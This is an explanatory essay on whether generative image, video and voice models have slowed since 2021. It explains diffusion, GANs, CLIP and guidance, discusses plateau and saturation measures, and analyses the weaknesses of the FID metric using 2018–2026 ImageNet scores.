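# Has progress in image, video and voice generation slowed since 2021?

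## How generative models work and what happened in 2021

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new images, video or sound like them. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (2023) traces the idea to statistical models of the 1950s, which generated speech and other sequences. By the end of the 2010s, a neural network could produce a convincing human face if it had been trained almost entirely on faces, but pictures made from a written description were still crude. In 2021 researchers combined several lines of work, and by the end of 2022 anyone with a web browser could type a sentence and get a picture of it.

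Researchers disagree about what has happened since. *The Turning Point in Image Generation*, a late 2025 essay by a researcher who builds image generators, argues that the core tasks are largely solved and that another breakthrough of that size will be hard to find, but grants that the models keep getting better. These claims are compatible, since one is about research and the other about output, but people often confuse them when they talk about a "plateau". Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and which parts were new in 2021.

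### Drawing samples from a learned distribution

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If a computer fills in the list at random, the result is almost always static, because only a tiny fraction of possible lists look like photographs. Training fits a neural network to a probability distribution that gives high probability to lists that resemble the training pictures and almost none to static. Generating a picture means drawing a new sample from that distribution. There are several ways to do this without writing out the distribution itself.

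In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It has two parts. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes in an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Both train on one quantity:

average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow's team compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces a finished picture in a single pass. Shirvani (2026) recounts in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, that GANs improved dramatically from about 2018. They were still difficult to train. If the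 generator gets too far ahead of the discriminator, it can turn many different random inputs into the same picture, so the output looks good but hardly varies.

Autoregressive models avoid the contest. They build a picture one piece at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence one word at a time, and they rest on an identity from probability theory:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 given x_1) · p(x_3 given x_1 and x_2) · …

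In early versions, the pieces were pixels in reading order. The network assigned a probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next colour channel, the program sampled one value, and the process repeated. Training is stable because every step has a known right answer. Generation is slow because our 256-by-256 picture needs 196,608 samples, and each can be taken only after the ones before it.

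From 2017 many of these models used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had devised for translating text. In its central operation, called attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for every element of a sequence, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query of one element with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. The word "red" in a caption can therefore affect the part of the picture where a red hat goes, however far apart the two are in the sequence. Because the network compares every element with every other, a sequence of 1,024 elements needs about a million comparisons, and one of 196,608 needs nearly 39 billion. Anyone who wanted transformers to make pictures had to shorten the sequence first. Image GPT, an early model, did this by shrinking pictures to thumbnails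 and reducing their colours to a palette of 512.

### Diffusion: adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove noise. It makes an output by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how substances spread through a liquid, but their images could not compete with those of GANs. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a version that could.

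Training begins by spoiling good pictures. The formula for one pixel is

x_t = sqrt(a)·x_0 + sqrt(1−a)·noise

where x_0 is the original value, x_t the value after t steps of noising, and "noise" a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The number a sets how much of the original survives. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Take a bright pixel, x_0 = 0.8, at a stage where a = 0.25, and suppose the random draw is −0.4:

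x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4) = 0.4 − 0.346 ≈ 0.05

The bright pixel has become mid-grey. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule sqrt(a) ends at roughly 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture remains. The formula also gives the noisy picture at any step directly, so a training program can pick a picture, a step and a draw of noise at random without simulating the steps in between.

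The network then receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise. The training program compares this prediction with the noise it actually added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Predicting the noise requires information about what pictures look like, even though the procedure includes no measure of beauty or realism. For example, speckle is probably noise on a plain wall but probably not on a trout.

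A good noise predictor can run the process backwards. If the network outputs exactly −0.4 for our grey pixel, rearranging the formula recovers the original:

x_0 = (0.054 + 0.866 × 0.4) / 0.5 ≈ 0.8

In practice the predicted noise is never exact, and errors matter most when the noise is heaviest. At a = 0.25, a mistake of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the recovered pixel by 0.17. At a = 0.01, the same mistake shifts it by 1.0, half the distance from black to white. A more basic problem is that pure noise is compatible with any picture, so a network that minimises squared error would predict an average of the possible pictures, which would look like a blur. The sampler therefore removes the noise gradually. At each step it subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh randomness, and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result. The layout is settled in the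 early steps and the texture in the later ones.

Ho and colleagues' diffusion model needed 1,000 passes through the neural network to generate each image, while a GAN needs one. A sampling method called DDIM soon let the same trained network skip most of the steps, and Shirvani puts the speed-up at ten to fifty times. Slowness was still the main complaint about diffusion models at the start of 2021.

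### Latent space, captions and guidance

Most of the numbers in a picture carry detail that a viewer barely notices, and an autoencoder exploits this. One network (the encoder) compresses the picture, another (the decoder) rebuilds it, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The compressed form is the latent space. A generative model can work entirely in that space, and the decoder then produces the final pixels. In one common set-up that Shirvani describes, a 256-by-256 colour picture becomes a block of 32 by 32 by 4 numbers, so each step processes 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608, or 48 times fewer. Some encoders also replace each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook, which gives a transformer a sequence of discrete symbols, or tokens, as it would get from text.

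CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI, the American AI company, trained on captioned images, provided the link between words and pictures. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other converts a caption into a list of the same length. Suppose a training batch holds 1,000 captioned pictures. The program scores the similarity of all one million possible pairings, then adjusts both networks so that the scores of the 1,000 true pairs rise and those of the 999,000 mismatches fall. Earlier image classifiers had depended on people sorting pictures into fixed categories. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), argues that text already on the internet can replace this sorting, at far larger scale and without a predetermined list of labels. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, but its score for how well a caption fits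 a picture was enough to steer programs that do.

Steering of this kind goes by the name of guidance. One method uses a separate classifier: at each denoising step the program works out which small change to the noisy picture would make the classifier more confident of the desired label, and nudges the picture that way. Ho and Salimans found a way to do without the classifier. They blanked out the label in a random fraction of the training examples, so that one network could predict noise both with a description and without one. At generation time the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

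guided noise = (1 + w)·(prediction with the description) − w·(prediction without it)

Suppose the prediction for the grey pixel is −0.4 with the prompt and −0.3 without. With w = 1, the guided noise is 2 × (−0.4) − 1 × (−0.3) = −0.5, and the estimate of the clean pixel rises from 0.80 to 0.97. With w = 3, the estimate would be 1.32, which is brighter than white. This matches what users see: a little guidance makes a picture fit its description better, but a lot makes images harsh, over-sharp and similar to one another. Guidance also doubles the computation, because every step now takes two network evaluations.

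### January 2021 to the end of 2022

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021 together with DALL·E, a model that made pictures from captions. DALL·E was a transformer, not a diffusion model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), it had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated a caption and a picture as a single sequence of up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens from a 32-by-32 grid, which it predicted one after another. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the size of its training set as 250 million text–image pairs, which was unprecedented.

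OpenAI chose the samples that impressed the public by generating 512 pictures for each caption, ranking them with CLIP and showing the top 32. It also reported the model's failures. To draw a hedgehog with a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers, the model had to match each colour to the right garment. As captions included more objects, it mixed up their colours and its success rate fell sharply. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning could also ruin the result. OpenAI did not release the model, but it published CLIP, and within weeks hobbyists and researchers were using CLIP scores to steer existing GANs towards images that matched a written prompt.

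In May, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reported in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that diffusion models had overtaken GANs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses the internal features of one older neural network to compute a statistical distance between generated and real images. Lower scores are better. At 256 by 256 pixels, their guided diffusion model scored 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the best GAN for which they had results.

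Dhariwal and Nichol's gains came partly from changes to the network design. They tried more attention, different building blocks and other variations, and the best combination cut the FID by 3 points from 13.21 on a smaller image size. Without guidance, the improved model still had an FID of 10.94 at 256 by 256, well behind the GAN. Classifier guidance put it ahead. Dhariwal and Nichol acknowledge that the idea of guiding a diffusion model with a classifier was already in the 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein's team. They added a scale factor to turn the guidance up and showed that doing so worked.

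The diffusion model did not beat BigGAN-deep on every measure. BigGAN-deep scored slightly higher on the realism of individual pictures, at 0.87 to 0.82. The diffusion model scored higher on variety, at 0.52 to 0.28 on a measure of how much of the real data the samples covered. It produced single flamingos, and it produced the tench, a freshwater fish, without an angler holding it up; BigGAN-deep missed such cases. The GAN was still faster. The diffusion model's headline result took 250 denoising steps per picture, although with 25 steps its FID was still a respectable 5.44. "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" also suggests replacing the classifier with a version of CLIP, so that a caption could guide the model.

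Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues tried that in GLIDE, published in December 2021. They built a diffusion model that took captions as input and steered it either with CLIP or with the classifier-free formula above. Human judges preferred the classifier-free pictures, so within seven months a simpler method had done better than CLIP at steering.

Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion the same month. They first trained an autoencoder, then ran the diffusion process in its compressed latent space. Attention let each region of the compressed image draw on the most relevant words in the caption. The denoiser was a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse summary and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. U-Nets were the usual choice until transformers replaced them. None of these components was startling, but together they made text-to-image generation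 accessible to people outside large companies. *From U-Nets to DiTs*, a history of these network designs from ICLR Blogposts, treats latent diffusion as the breakthrough for text-to-image generation.

The best-known systems came in 2022. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 replaced its predecessor's token-by-token method with two steps. One model turned the caption into the CLIP numbers of a suitable picture, and a diffusion model then turned those numbers into the picture. Google's Imagen was simpler and used a large language model, trained on text alone, to represent the caption. Midjourney sold access to its own diffusion system. An artist used it to make *Théâtre d'Opéra Spatial*, which *State of the Art on Artificial Intelligence Resources for Interaction Media Design* (2025) counts among the most controversial images in digital art. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of latent diffusion, was free to download.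 Its denoising network had about 860 million parameters, a fourteenth as many as the first DALL·E. The essay on the turning point credits Stable Diffusion's success more to the many developers who could now examine the model and build on it than to its pictures.

Shirvani collects FID scores for images generated from captions in a standard set of everyday photographs that the models had not trained on. The first DALL·E scored 17.89, GLIDE 12.24, DALL·E 2 10.39 and Imagen 7.27, so the score more than halved in about a year and a half. FID only roughly approximates human judgement, as Dhariwal and Nichol warned, but here the ranking agrees with how the samples look.

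### How much of it was new

Very little of this machinery dates from 2021.

| Part | Earlier appearance | Where it surfaced in 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned compression of images | 2013; with a codebook, 2017 | DALL·E's image tokens, latent diffusion |
| Diffusion | 2015; competitive with GANs in 2020 | GLIDE, latent diffusion, DALL·E 2, Imagen |
| Guidance by a classifier | 2015 | The ImageNet result of May 2021 |
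| Neural networks that draw from captions | 2016, with GANs | DALL·E and everything after it |
| Transformer | 2017 | DALL·E, the text side of later systems |

The leap that the public saw came mostly from combining methods that had matured separately for four to eight years and training them on the large collections of captioned images that were by then available. But some of the work was new. Nobody had trained an image generator on hundreds of millions of captioned images before, CLIP linked language to vision more broadly than any earlier model, and classifier-free guidance was a new technique, though its formula is short.

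Several older lines of work paid off at once in 2021, so almost any other year will look slow by comparison, and slower progress afterwards is weak evidence that research has stalled. Research can also advance before the best output shows it. Between 2015 and 2020, diffusion produced worse pictures than its rivals, and someone judging the field by its best output in 2018 would have had no reason to mention it. The timing also differs between media. The turning-point essay dates video's jump to February 2024, with OpenAI's Sora, whereas speech had made its jump before 2021.

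## What counts as a slowdown, a plateau or a saturated benchmark

A slowdown is a fall in the rate of improvement on a stated measure. A plateau is a period in which improvement on a stated measure is close to zero. Suppose judges mistake 20 of every 100 pictures from the best model for photographs in the first year, 50 in the second, 70 in the third and 80 in the fourth. The fourth year's model is the best so far, but progress has slowed because the yearly gain fell from 30 to 20 to 10. Two people can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether progress has slowed, if one is judging how good the models are and the other how fast they are improving.

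Anyone who claims progress has plateaued also has to say how small a gain still counts as a plateau. If the result varies by 3 points from one panel of judges to the next, a gain of 2 points in a year could reflect a plateau or slow progress that will add up to 20 points in a decade.

### Saturated tests and finished tasks

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the leading models' scores be so close that chance could explain the differences, and that they be near the highest score the test allows in practice. If the scores are close but well below that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated, and the leading models may share a weakness that a later method will remove.

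To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the uncertainty in those scores. They call this ratio R. Their index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as R grows. Of 60 text-only benchmarks for language models, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

That count deserves some caution because the labels depend heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, so 400 questions count as 20. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.84, or high. With all 400 questions counted, it is 0.03, or low. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly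 changed, but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 40%.

A task is finished when systems do it reliably and there is nothing left to improve. Any fair test of a finished task will be saturated, but a test can also be saturated because its questions are too easy to reveal the remaining faults. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the test, such as harder examples or user complaints.

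GenEval, an image generation benchmark from 2023, checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that the best scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90, and they regard the test as saturated. They then wrote 801 harder prompts, such as requests for 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, did best among the image generators and met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks scored. This shows that image generators still can't reliably follow some written requests, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests fail, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are hard for current models.

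Near a benchmark's ceiling, scores can also rank models in the wrong order. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), by the Boogu Team, the developer of an open image generator, compares six recent models. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 ranked first when people chose between pairs of pictures, but in the middle on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a test with longer prompts. One version of the team's own model scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the released version, which the team considers stronger, scored 0.85. Six models are a small sample, and the team has an interest in playing down a test on which its released model does worse. But the result for GPT-Image-2, a competitor's model, also suggests that these scores can misorder models.

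### The scale can decide the verdict

Suppose an error rate, measured at equal intervals, falls from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. Progress is slowing if measured in percentage points (4, 2, then 1) but steady if measured proportionally, because the error halves each time. If the error instead falls from 8% to 6%, 4% and then 2%, progress is steady in percentage points but speeds up proportionally, with cuts of a quarter, a third and then a half.

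OpenAI's image models show the same ambiguity on the GenOlympiad prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 met all the requirements in 6.0% of the tasks, GPT-Image-2 in 10.2% and GPT-Image-2.5 in 14.9%. Progress per release sped up when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 4.2 to a gain of 4.7, but slowed down in relative terms, from a 70% increase to a 46% increase.

Economists have had this argument about productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted two curves to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019. The first assumed that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year. Actual productivity fell well short of that curve, which is the well-known productivity slowdown. The second assumed that productivity rises by the same amount each year, about 2.5% of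 its 1947 level, and compared with that curve there was no slowdown. Under the second assumption, the percentage growth rate still halves in the first forty years, because productivity doubles while the yearly increase stays the same.

But some slowdowns appear whether progress is measured in points or in ratios, and those are much harder to dismiss. *Additive Growth*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also measures productivity in equal steps, and it finds steady growth in America but a slowdown in the euro area since the late 1990s. Similarly, if an error rate fell from 8% to 4%, then to 3% and 2.8%, the improvement would be slowing in both points and ratios.

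Another problem with percentage scores is that they cannot pass 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses language models that make many attempts at each problem. Between about 20% and 80%, their scores rise by nearly the same amount each time the number of attempts is multiplied by a fixed factor. These gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%, however good the models become.

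The right scale depends on how the output will be used. A person who needs one picture and can retry will barely notice if the failure rate drops from 1% to 0.5%. But if all 100 shots of a film must come out right the first time, and failures are independent, the same drop raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%.

### Five things that can slow separately

The measure matters as much as the scale, because "progress" in generated media covers at least five different things.

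Realism is how easily a viewer or listener could mistake the output for a real photograph, film or recording. Researchers estimate it with FID, the statistical distance described earlier, and with preference ratings computed from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Preference ratings only rank models relative to one another, so they would not change if every model improved by the same amount.

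Prompt accuracy is the degree to which an output contains what the prompt asked for, and it can differ from visual quality. On the GenOlympiad test, OpenAI's flagship language model, GPT-6 Astra, drew pictures by writing code. It met every requirement in 40.5% of tasks and scored 4.61 out of 10 for looks. OpenAI's dedicated image generator, GPT-Image-2.5, met every requirement in 14.9% of tasks but scored higher for looks, at 5.51. Another AI model gave the scores for looks, so they are only a rough guide to what people would think. The gap in accuracy is too wide to be explained by scoring noise.

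Reliability over length matters most for video and speech. A model may produce a convincing five-second clip but change a character's coat by the second minute of a longer one. In video, the persistence of people, objects and settings from frame to frame and shot to shot is called temporal consistency. Videos can also drift, which means that small errors build up when a model continues a video from its own earlier output. The usable length of a video can grow tenfold in a year without any improvement in the best single frame.

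Cost at fixed quality is the money needed to produce an output of a given quality. It depends partly on the price of chips and electricity and partly on the number of network evaluations (passes through the neural network) each output needs. Reducing that number is a technical advance even if the output is no better.

The supply of new ideas is different in kind because it is an input to research and can't be seen in a picture. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It finds that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips have kept improving at a steady percentage rate, but each researcher now contributes far less to that rate.

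Even this finding depends on the scale used to measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the work, points out that after about 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds about 32 million times as much density as the first. Measured as density added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a millionfold.

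### Three imagined fields

Growing budgets alone can keep a field improving. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI's measurements from 2020 imply that halving a language model's error at predicting text takes about a million times as much computing, or twenty doublings. If budgets and computing doubled every year and nothing else changed, the error would fall by about 3.4% a year and halve in twenty years. Measured by that yearly percentage, the outputs would not slow down. Algorithmic efficiency, the quality reached for a given amount of computing, would still be on a plateau, and so would the supply of new ideas. Improvement would stop when budgets stopped growing, with no earlier sign in the quality of the output.

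In another field, the leading models all score 98% or 99% on the main benchmark, yet customers still send back pictures with fused fingers. The benchmark is saturated, but the task is unfinished. Researchers can't tell from this whether the field has slowed, because faults may be declining faster than ever or the models may have stopped improving two years ago. To find out, they would need to run both older and newer models through a test that includes these faults. Testing only this year's models would show how good they are now, but not how quickly models have improved.

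If the best available output stays at the same quality while cost falls a hundredfold, quality has plateaued. Research may still be healthy, depending on where the saving came from. The field may have contributed nothing if chips became a hundred times cheaper, but it contributed a great deal if a new sampling method needs 10 network evaluations instead of 1,000. Users can also turn lower cost into higher quality by generating a hundred pictures for the former price of one and keeping the best, much as OpenAI did with its DALL·E samples.

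### The plateau argument in four premises

The claim that research has stalled since 2021 is an argument with several parts:

1. Outputs have improved less each year since the leap.
2. Our measures capture what matters.
3. Later gains came from scale, not ideas.
4. A few years are enough to show a trend.

Therefore fundamental research is slowing.

Fundamental research here means work that supplies a new principle or method, rather than tuning, enlarging or combining known ones. Much of the 2021 leap was not fundamental by that standard either, and a fair comparison must apply it to both periods. A slowdown in fundamental research could mean that fewer new ideas arrive each year, or that the same number come from a much larger body of researchers. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures would support only the second claim.

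The claim that yearly gains have shrunk would be refuted by a measure, applied in the same way to every year's models, on which gains have held steady or grown. The refutation would apply only to what that measure tracks. Steady gains in video length, for example, would not show that the realism of still pictures is improving as fast as before. Whoever runs the comparison should decide whether to express gains as points or ratios before seeing the data, because that choice can determine whether the gains appear to shrink.

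Blind comparisons could show that the premise about measurement is wrong. If people reliably preferred newer outputs that the standard scores rated no higher, the scores would be missing something people care about. The reversals that the Boogu Team found are evidence of this kind, though only for two tests of prompt accuracy. If the premise is wrong, flat scores cannot show that outputs have stopped improving, though that would not prove that they have kept improving.

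Researchers could test the premise about scale by training a 2021 method with today's data and computing, then comparing it with a current model. If the current model were still clearly better, something other than scale would have to explain the difference. Training a current method with 2021 levels of data and computing would test the same premise. Even if the premise is true, outputs can keep improving quickly. *The Turning Point in Image Generation* reports no sign that returns from scale are diminishing, which is partly why its author worries about what is left for researchers to do.

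The premise about time would fail if periods of similar length had misled observers before, as diffusion's early years could have done, or if the measurements were too noisy for a period this short. Jones and colleagues roughly calculate that, for productivity growing 2% a year with measurement noise of 1%, it takes ten to twelve years to distinguish steady percentage growth from growth in equal steps. Generated media may well have both faster change, which would shorten that wait, and noisier measurements, which would lengthen it.

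## Image realism: whether measured quality has stopped improving

Diffusion models overtook GANs in 2021 on FID, a measure of image realism on which lower is better, and scores have kept improving. The best published figure on ImageNet fell from 6.90 in 2018 to 0.72 in 2026. A fresh set of real photographs scores 1.68, so by this measure the best generated images are more realistic than real photographs, yet people who compare the two still prefer the real ones. To tell whether realism has stopped improving, we therefore need to know what went wrong with FID and what other measurements show.

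### How FID works

Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated pictures and the photographs in the training set. A program passes every picture through Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, and records 2,048 numbers for each one, the picture's features. For each collection it then works out the mean of every feature, μ, and the covariance, Σ, which is a table of how much the features vary and how far they vary together. With r for the real pictures and g for the generated ones, the score is

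FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

The part before the plus sign adds up the squared differences between the means. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a table, and here it measures the difference in spread. With only one feature the formula shrinks to

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. Suppose the real pictures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2 × √(1 × 4) = 1, which equals (1 − 2)². The distance is 2.

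FID scores a whole set of images, not a single picture. It depends only on the means and covariances of features from one old classifier. Most criticism of FID concerns its reliance on either those two statistics or that classifier.

### ImageNet scores from 2018 to 2026

Developers usually score their own models with their own code, so differences between published scores reflect both progress and differences in procedure. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for recent models in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by generating 50,000 images with the released version of each model and scoring them all in the same way. The published scores below come from lists in *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (Yue, Jia and colleagues, 2026) and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026). All are for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

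| Year | Model | Published FID | FID in the common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BigGAN-deep | 6.90 | – |
| 2021 | Guided diffusion (Dhariwal and Nichol) | 4.59 | – |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | – |
| 2024 | SiT-XL/2 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 2024 | SiD2 | 1.38 | – |
| 2025 | REPA | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | REPA-E | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2025 | SFD-XXL | 1.04 | – |
| 2026 | GenFirst | 0.97 | – |
| 2026 | iMF-XL, trained on FID | 0.72 | 0.72 |
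| – | Real validation photographs | – | 1.68 |

Where a model has both scores, they differ by less than 5%, so differences in procedure can't explain the long decline. It is harder to say whether the decline has slowed. The best score in the table halved between 2021 and 2022. It then fell by about 23% a year until 2024 and by 25% in 2025. In 2026 it fell by 7% if GenFirst counts as the record holder, or by 31% if the model trained on FID does.

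The validation photographs are real ImageNet pictures that developers keep out of training. They score 1.68 rather than 0 because two collections of photographs never have exactly the same statistics. A generator can score lower than they do because FID compares its output with the training set it learned from. Below 1.68, a lower score might therefore reflect better pictures or only a closer match to the training set's statistics.

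### Training a generator on its own test

The FID formula is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a tiny change to the generator would change the score. In principle, developers could have trained on FID from the start, but a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and one training step handles about a thousand.

Yang and colleagues kept a running average over the features of recently generated pictures, computed FID from that average, and corrected the generator only through its latest 1,024 pictures. When they used the latest pictures alone, a small generator got worse, going from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running average it reached 0.81, and three larger generators reached 0.72 after longer training. (The same method can turn a slow, many-step model into one that needs a single network evaluation.)

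The pictures improved too, but less than the score did. Yang and colleagues concede that their model, with an FID of 0.81, doesn't necessarily look better than other generators that score between 1.0 and 1.5. They also deliberately misused the method, making each training correction a hundred times larger. The resulting pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, but their FID was 2.09, slightly better than that of SiT, one of the leading research models of 2024.

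FID can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Yue and colleagues found that training much longer on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, lowered their model's FID to 0.94 but didn't make its images proportionally clearer. On ImageNet, extra generation steps lowered the score and sharpened local edges, but could also make the structure of objects more abstract. They published scores for the models whose images looked best to them, rather than the lowest scores they could get.

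### Six feature spaces instead of one

One remedy is to repeat the calculation with other networks. Yang and colleagues added five to Inception: ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Their developers trained them on different tasks. CLIP, for example, matches captions to pictures, and MAE fills in hidden patches. Raw distances from different networks aren't comparable, so Yang and colleagues divide each by the distance that real photographs get:

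ratio = distance(generated, training) / distance(validation, training)

Real validation photographs score exactly 1 on every network. The six-space ratio is the average of the six ratios. The table gives it for some of the same models. It also gives the CLIP ratio, because Yang and colleagues did not use CLIP as a target for any of the models they trained.

| Year | Model | FID | Six-space ratio | CLIP ratio |
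|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2024 | SiT-XL/2 | 2.12 | 8.44 | 17.69 |
| 2025 | REPA | 1.42 | 5.45 | 12.65 |
| 2025 | REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 | 6.28 |
| 2026 | iMF-XL, trained on FID | 0.72 | 6.01 | 13.64 |
| 2026 | pMF-H, trained on three networks | 0.77 | 1.89 | 5.77 |

The model with the lowest FID does worse on the other networks than REPA, whose FID is twice as high. Three models reached an FID of 0.72, but their six-space ratios are 4.86, 6.01 and 10.18, so models with the same FID can perform very differently on the other networks. For one of the three, training on FID raised the ratio from 7.66 to 10.18.

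The best model at this picture size is still 1.89 times as far from the training images as real photographs are. (Because FID adds up squares, a ratio of 1.89 on a single network would mean a distance about 1.4 times as long.) A 512 by 512 pixel version scores 1.81. The 1.89 is an average of scores that vary widely between networks. On Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE, the best model scores between 0.35 and 0.57, which puts it closer to the training images than real photographs are. On CLIP it scores 5.77, which makes up half of the total.

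The average also overstates this model's improvement, because Yang and colleagues trained it on three of the six networks: Inception, MAE and SigLIP2. On the other three, its mean ratio is 2.69, compared with 3.33 for REPA-E. The improvement over the best earlier model is 38% on all six networks, 19% on the three not used in training, and 8% on CLIP alone.

The common test still gives the clearest evidence on yearly progress. Between SiT in 2024 and REPA-E in 2025, FID fell by 45% and the six-space ratio fell by 64%. REPA and REPA-E both already scored better than the real photographs on FID, so generators were closing a gap that FID no longer measured. Both models use features from a pretrained vision network during training, which may help them on similar networks, but their CLIP ratios also fell steeply. The smaller CLIP gain in 2026 could be the start of a slowdown, though it comes from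 a single comparison between models that different teams built with different aims.

Six networks can all miss the same flaws, so Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. Each trial showed two grids of nine unselected pictures from the same ImageNet category, for instance nine generated images and nine real photographs of one dog breed. The program hid the source of each grid and randomized which side it appeared on. Voters chose the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes, about 170 each. Some trials compared a generator before and after the new training, and others compared one of three generators with real photographs.

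Voters preferred the newly trained version in all three families of generator. The most popular generator, pMF-H with the new training, still lost to real photographs. Its FID is far better than theirs (0.77 against 1.68, where lower is better), so FID gets the order wrong on this comparison. The panel had only 17 people, and viewing nine pictures at a time makes distorted objects easier to notice than a lack of variety across thousands of images. A test of variety might have given a different result, but the vote on fidelity and the six-space ratio both put the photographs ahead.

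### Luck, blind spots and missing variety

Retraining a model from a different random start changes its FID. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one medium-sized model with the same recipe and generated ten sets of pictures from each. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. They are high because the model was fairly small and ran without guidance. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures from the same copy did, but most papers report a single training run. Bigger models and longer training barely reduced the relative spread.

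Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap under about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient, because 1.3% is the typical variation of one run and a comparison involves two. If both runs vary independently by that much, the difference has to reach about 3.6% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The drop from 1.04 to 0.97 is large enough, assuming the noise is similar for those models. Chance could determine the order of models with close scores, such as REPA-E at 1.12 and its rival RAE at 1.13, but it can't explain the fall from 4.59 to about 1.

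The other weakness is in the FID formula itself, which compares only the mean and spread of the features. A bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has the same mean and spread as a coin toss that gives −1 or +1. With one feature, the FID between them is therefore 0, even though most of the bell curve's values are near 0 and none of the coin toss's are. Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for any collection that varies at all, there is a different collection whose FID from it is 0.

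Chen then applied this to images, starting from random noise and adjusting 512 images only until their Inception means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The results still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs. Sets this small inflate FID, so neither number is comparable with 1.68. The experiment shows that a low FID can't establish realism without other evidence. It doesn't imply that the leading ImageNet scores are fraudulent, since no developer would release a model that made such images. FID is also the same if the two collections are swapped, so it can't distinguish a generator with too little variety from one with too much.

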